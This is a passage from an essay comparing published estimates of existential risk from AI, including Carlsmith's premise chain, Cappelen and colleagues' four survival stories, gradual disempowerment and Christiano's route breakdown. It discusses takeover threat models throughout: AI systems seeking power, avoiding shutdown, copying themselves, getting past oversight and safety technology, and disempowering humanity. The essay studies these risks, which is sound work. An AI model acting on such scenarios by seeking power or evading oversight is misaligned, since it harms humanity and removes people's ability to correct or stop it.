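Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, quotes Yudkowsky's list of the mistakes involved: people don't revise their beliefs enough after assuming that the earlier stages have happened, they forget that the event could come about in other ways, and they prefer middling probabilities. Someone who is 95% confident in each of six premises should put the probability that all six are true at 74%, but if modesty leads them to say 80% for each, they will get 26%.

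A shorter argument is less prone to this. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, used Carlsmith's three-premise version and gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He suspected 77% was still too low, partly because of the fallacy.

An estimate with fewer premises can hide separate conditions inside one probability. Soares gives his last premise 95%, and it covers the failures, the attempts to correct them, the disempowerment and whether that disempowerment is a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave the same premise 20%, and on a log scale this difference accounts for about 55% of the gap between their totals. Readers cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the two disagree about the power of AI systems or about how well people would respond, but Soares's comments show that much of his reason is technical.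 He expects a sufficiently capable system to be able to design something like nanomachines that kill everyone at once, and he thinks the main obstacle to building them is the quality of thought required. A longer chain of premises may understate the risk, but it makes technical and institutional premises easier to separate.

Adding stages to an estimate can also exaggerate the risk. Harms imagines someone who divides the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each one, because 99% sounds reasonable. This implies a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century.

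Harms was replying to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The review contains a recent breakdown, detailed enough to sort, of five ways to avoid catastrophe from misalignment. Each has a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed. The log shares and verdicts in the table are not the blogger's.

| Way of avoiding catastrophe | Chance that it works | Log share | Kind |
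|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 3% | Mixed, because it includes a global ban |
| Ordinary training aligns them well enough | 70% | 33% | Technical |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 33% | Mixed, because developers have to use the methods |
| People notice near misses and shut the systems down | 60% | 25% | Mostly institutional |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 6% | Mostly technical |

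The chance that all five fail is 2.6%. The mostly technical rows account for 39% of the log total, the mixed rows for 36% and the mostly institutional row for 25%.

Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the fallacy, saying that each probability was already conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. The blogger added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the many probabilities an argument needs. Harms replied that someone can say they have assumed the earlier failures without properly imagining them. He also said the estimate left out some routes, including deliberate misuse. The blogger separately gave misuse a probability of 8%, about three times the figure for misalignment.

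One of Harms's objections applies to any estimate with an institutional premise. The blogger is optimistic partly because people might ban or shut down dangerous AI. Harms thinks it is a mistake to say that the risk is low because "we might stop". People reassured by such an estimate could become less likely to take the action it depends on.

### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each of their four "survival stories", one of these premises is false. Their approach requires optimists to explain how humanity would survive, instead of only pointing out that stories of destruction are speculative.

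The verdicts in the table come from applying the test to their stories.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Science proves too difficult for anyone to build extremely powerful AI | Technical, unless the obstacle is a lack of money or talent |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Institutional |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity | Mixed, mostly technical |
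| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that want to destroy humanity | Mixed |

Cappelen and colleagues noticed the problem in the first row. Scientific progress needs investment, talent and suitable norms, so research that stalled for lack of funding could count as either kind of plateau, and they let the reader choose which. Under the test, a shortage of funds counts as institutional, even if it looks like a scientific failure from outside.

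Their estimates are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. They cover the next few thousand years instead of the period to 2070, and they include misuse, for example by terrorists. They count three outcomes as failures to survive: extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. A world in which AI systems governed but left people free in their personal lives would count as survival, whereas Carlsmith would count it as disempowerment.

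Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt a technical plateau. First, AI systems that improve AI could produce superintelligence. Second, even without superintelligence, millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy could be dangerous. Third, AI systems have improved predictably as developers used more computing power. Some critics think that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written data. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles might matter for decades but probably not for millennia. The recent growth in time horizons makes even a plateau lasting decades seem less likely.

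### Incentives against a ban

A ban would also have to last for thousands of years. One obstacle is that people do not agree that AI threatens their existence. Cappelen and colleagues quote a 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that governments could get industries to do unprofitable things during the world wars because everyone understood that there was an emergency. He saw no comparable agreement about AI.

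The other obstacles are incentives. AI has many commercial uses, and engineers enjoy building more powerful systems. As people come to depend on AI at work and in their private lives, giving it up becomes harder. Even developers who agreed that the danger was too great might be unable to stop racing one another.

Only the commercial incentive among these clearly depends on the economic system. Changing that system might therefore make a national ban easier, by removing companies with sales to protect, but it would help much less with a worldwide ban.

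Cappelen and colleagues see three routes to a ban. First, humanity might decide on reflection that AI is too dangerous, much as it ended chattel slavery, or rulers might ban AI to protect their own position. Second, AI systems might persuade people to stop. Third, accidents might frighten people into a ban. Small accidents are likely but unlikely to change much, and an accident large enough to force a ban is much less likely. People would also have to blame the AI and believe that no simple repair would prevent a repeat. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but air pollution kills about seven million people a year and nobody has systematically banned the machines that cause it.

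This creates a conflict between the stories. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody then sees a need for a ban, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They want more work on turning any accident into support for a ban, though they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. A technical improvement could thus make an institutional safeguard less likely, and shares calculated from fixed probabilities would not reflect this effect.

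Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that useful accidents will happen in time, because a dangerous system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. They would rely on anger about lost jobs, which could unite workers and unions across borders. This works best if automation is rapid, so they suggest that supporters of a ban might at first oppose measures that reduce the harm to workers. They admit that this is ethically dubious and could lead to authoritarian rule.

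The plan would fail if dangerous systems came before mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred think that order is unlikely because investors need to see profits, so companies have to keep releasing products that replace workers. This reason depends on the economic system, and unusually, it suggests that markets might reduce the danger. A state could pay for a powerful system for years without selling anything, and the public might have no warning.

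Cappelen and colleagues are not convinced that worries about jobs would lead to a permanent ban on AI. They know of no good example of such worries permanently banning automation, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Workers in the United States also have little influence over Chinese policy, and any country that kept AI could expect its economy to pull ahead of those that banned it.

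### Alignment and oversight

The alignment story requires only that AI systems have no goal that destroying humanity would serve. They need not be good, and might, for example, care only about mathematics. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would last, because if such systems left Earth, developers would go back to building ones they could use. They also expect AI systems and humans to compete for resources and control, and they have little confidence in training based on human ratings of a model's answers.

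Another of their reasons depends on markets, though it sounds technical. Companies want AI workers that promote their interests, often at a rival's expense, so developers will train systems to favour some people over others. Under state planning, AI workers would have less reason to undermine other firms, but a government might train them to favour one country over another.

Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replies that conflict need not end in destruction. Nation-states also favour some people over others and often fight, but nobody would conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. Much like Thorstad, he argues that an AI might want some power without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. He also objects that half of the failures in a list that Cappelen and colleagues cite as evidence against a training method happened before that method was invented.

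The philosophers accepted much of this, but said they had argued only that alignment was less likely, not that it was impossible. They added that states deter one another because their strengths are comparable, and that humans might be unable to deter a superintelligent AI. They also made a more institutional argument, that AI systems may be more likely to seek power at humanity's expense if people constantly replace them, take the products of their labour and frustrate their goals. Commercial pressure to release new models could make such treatment more common, though a government that wanted the best models would also replace old ones.

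Every safeguard used in oversight relies on something fallible, such as a person watching a screen or a switch that has to work, and small risks add up over thousands of years. If oversight had a one in 1,000 chance of failing disastrously each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one such failure in 2,000 years would be 86%. AI could help to strengthen the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods in which new dangers emerge faster than safeguards improve. They also expect developers with a perfectly controlled system to give up a little control for a lot more power. That expectation combines a technical premise about how much power developers could gain with an institutional premise that they would accept the trade.

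The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks Cappelen and colleagues neglected another way humanity might survive. Many superhuman systems might exist, some or all of them misaligned, and each might stop the others from taking over. No human would be overseeing them in any normal sense. Cappelen and colleagues were willing to add this as a fifth story, but warned that the systems might fight instead of bargaining, and that an alignment tax could leave the aligned ones weaker.

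### Combining the stories

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They illustrate this with five imaginary people. The last column, which is not theirs, gives the ban's share of the total reduction in risk.

| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction | Ban's log share |
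|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 25% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 15% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 25% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by a factor of only nine on each story. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's view and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gave the two plateaus together an 80% chance would still need 75% confidence that alignment or oversight would work to keep the risk to 5%.

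Despite its name, this model does not resolve Soares and Lifland's objection. A single success is enough for survival, so the risk is still calculated by multiplying the probabilities that each safeguard fails. The difficulty of succeeding repeatedly is included only within each story, for example as the yearly risk to oversight.

The order of the stories also affects which one is credited with survival. The moderate optimist has a 50% chance of surviving through a technical plateau, but only a 6.25% chance of surviving through oversight, because oversight matters only if the other three have failed. If the four were independent and oversight came first, those figures would swap, but the log shares would remain at 25% each. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to two boats coming to rescue a castaway, whose chances don't depend on which boat is credited with the rescue.

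Dung's broader criticism is that the method gives an upper bound on the risk, since it may overlook ways to survive, whereas a chain like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, since it may overlook ways to fail. He suggests using both. If the lower bound came out above the upper one, at least one estimate would have to be wrong. Cappelen and colleagues accept the criticism in principle but doubt that they have overlooked much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away. Comparing the two bounds would require both methods to cover the same period and outcomes.

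Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that a person with no reason to favour any outcome should put the risk higher than the model first suggests, because of how the model's layers relate to one another. He also thinks that uncertainty about the available options and the possible states of the world affects any such estimate.

Vredenburgh challenges the assumption that a technical plateau would save humanity, because ordinary AI could still cause a catastrophe of Kasirzadeh's accumulative kind. She compares this to the financial crisis. After deregulation, banks held less and less cash, but they could borrow from one another, so failures did not prompt stricter rules until the whole system was fragile. An AI accident might likewise come too late for a ban to help. The philosophers reply that if fairly weak AI could destroy humanity over centuries, they would consider it too powerful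 for the situation to count as a technical plateau. Under their definition, bad institutions could therefore make even the plateau story, the most technical of the four, false.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a mostly institutional argument. They think economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI filled these roles more cheaply, people could lose their influence even if no AI system tried to seize power.

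The changes could reinforce one another. Companies that relied on AI would outcompete those that employed people, then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A government that drew its income from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as some oil-rich states do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's loss of influence could become permanent and amount to an existential catastrophe.

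The main technical premise is that AI can replace people in almost every role. The rest of the argument concerns what organisations would do with such AI. The argument about competition between companies applies only to some economic systems, but the argument about governments applies more generally. In a planned economy, a government that ran its factories and police with AI would also have little practical need for its citizens, who would have no private wealth to rely on.

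One objection is that if AI systems do what people ask, people could ask them for help in keeping control. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those who slowed down to do so might lose to competitors who did not. The objection's strength depends mainly on whether people would notice they were losing control and coordinate while they still had enough influence, which is largely an institutional question.

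Kulveit and colleagues give no probability for gradual disempowerment, so its log shares cannot be calculated. Like Kasirzadeh's 2040 story, it falls outside Carlsmith's estimate. If a reader accepted Carlsmith's 5.1% and also gave gradual disempowerment a 5% chance in the case where the catastrophe he describes does not happen, the total would be just under 10%. Nearly half of that would come from a mostly institutional route that is missing from Carlsmith's six premises.

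### Adding routes together

In April 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, published a breakdown that adds probabilities instead of multiplying them. He estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Route | Probability | Share of the total | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
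| AI takeover | 22% | 48% | Not divided finely enough to sort |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% | 20% | Mostly institutional |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% | 33% | Mostly institutional |

The shares and verdicts are not Christiano's. The routes do not overlap, so their shares can be added together. The two mostly institutional routes make up about half of the total. But every route requires extremely capable AI, and better institutions might also prevent some takeovers. Christiano warned readers not to take the figures as precise.

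His total is much higher than Carlsmith's partly because it covers more kinds of disaster. His takeover figure is closer in scope to Carlsmith's, and it includes a 7% chance that AI systems which do not take over will build later ones that do.

### Sceptics and worried experts

In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, 22 participants estimated the overall risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, rather than the probability of each premise in a chain. The median was initially 25% in the worried group and 0.10% among the sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

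Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. What they disagreed about was mainly the following:

- how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities in every relevant area;
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI;
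- how well society would respond to the danger.

By the test, the first three are mainly technical and only the last is mainly institutional, though spending affects the first and people's defences affect the third. This suggests that the disagreement was more about technology than about institutions, but the institute did not measure how much of the gap came from each item on the list.

One of the most informative questions they found, also a technical one, was whether independent evaluators would report by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about 5%, or one percentage point out of twenty.

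The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. This broader question covers slow institutional decline as well as sudden takeover, so the answers could reflect worries that the first question missed. It also covers a much longer period, and nobody asked the groups how much of their estimates came from slow decline and how much from sudden takeover.
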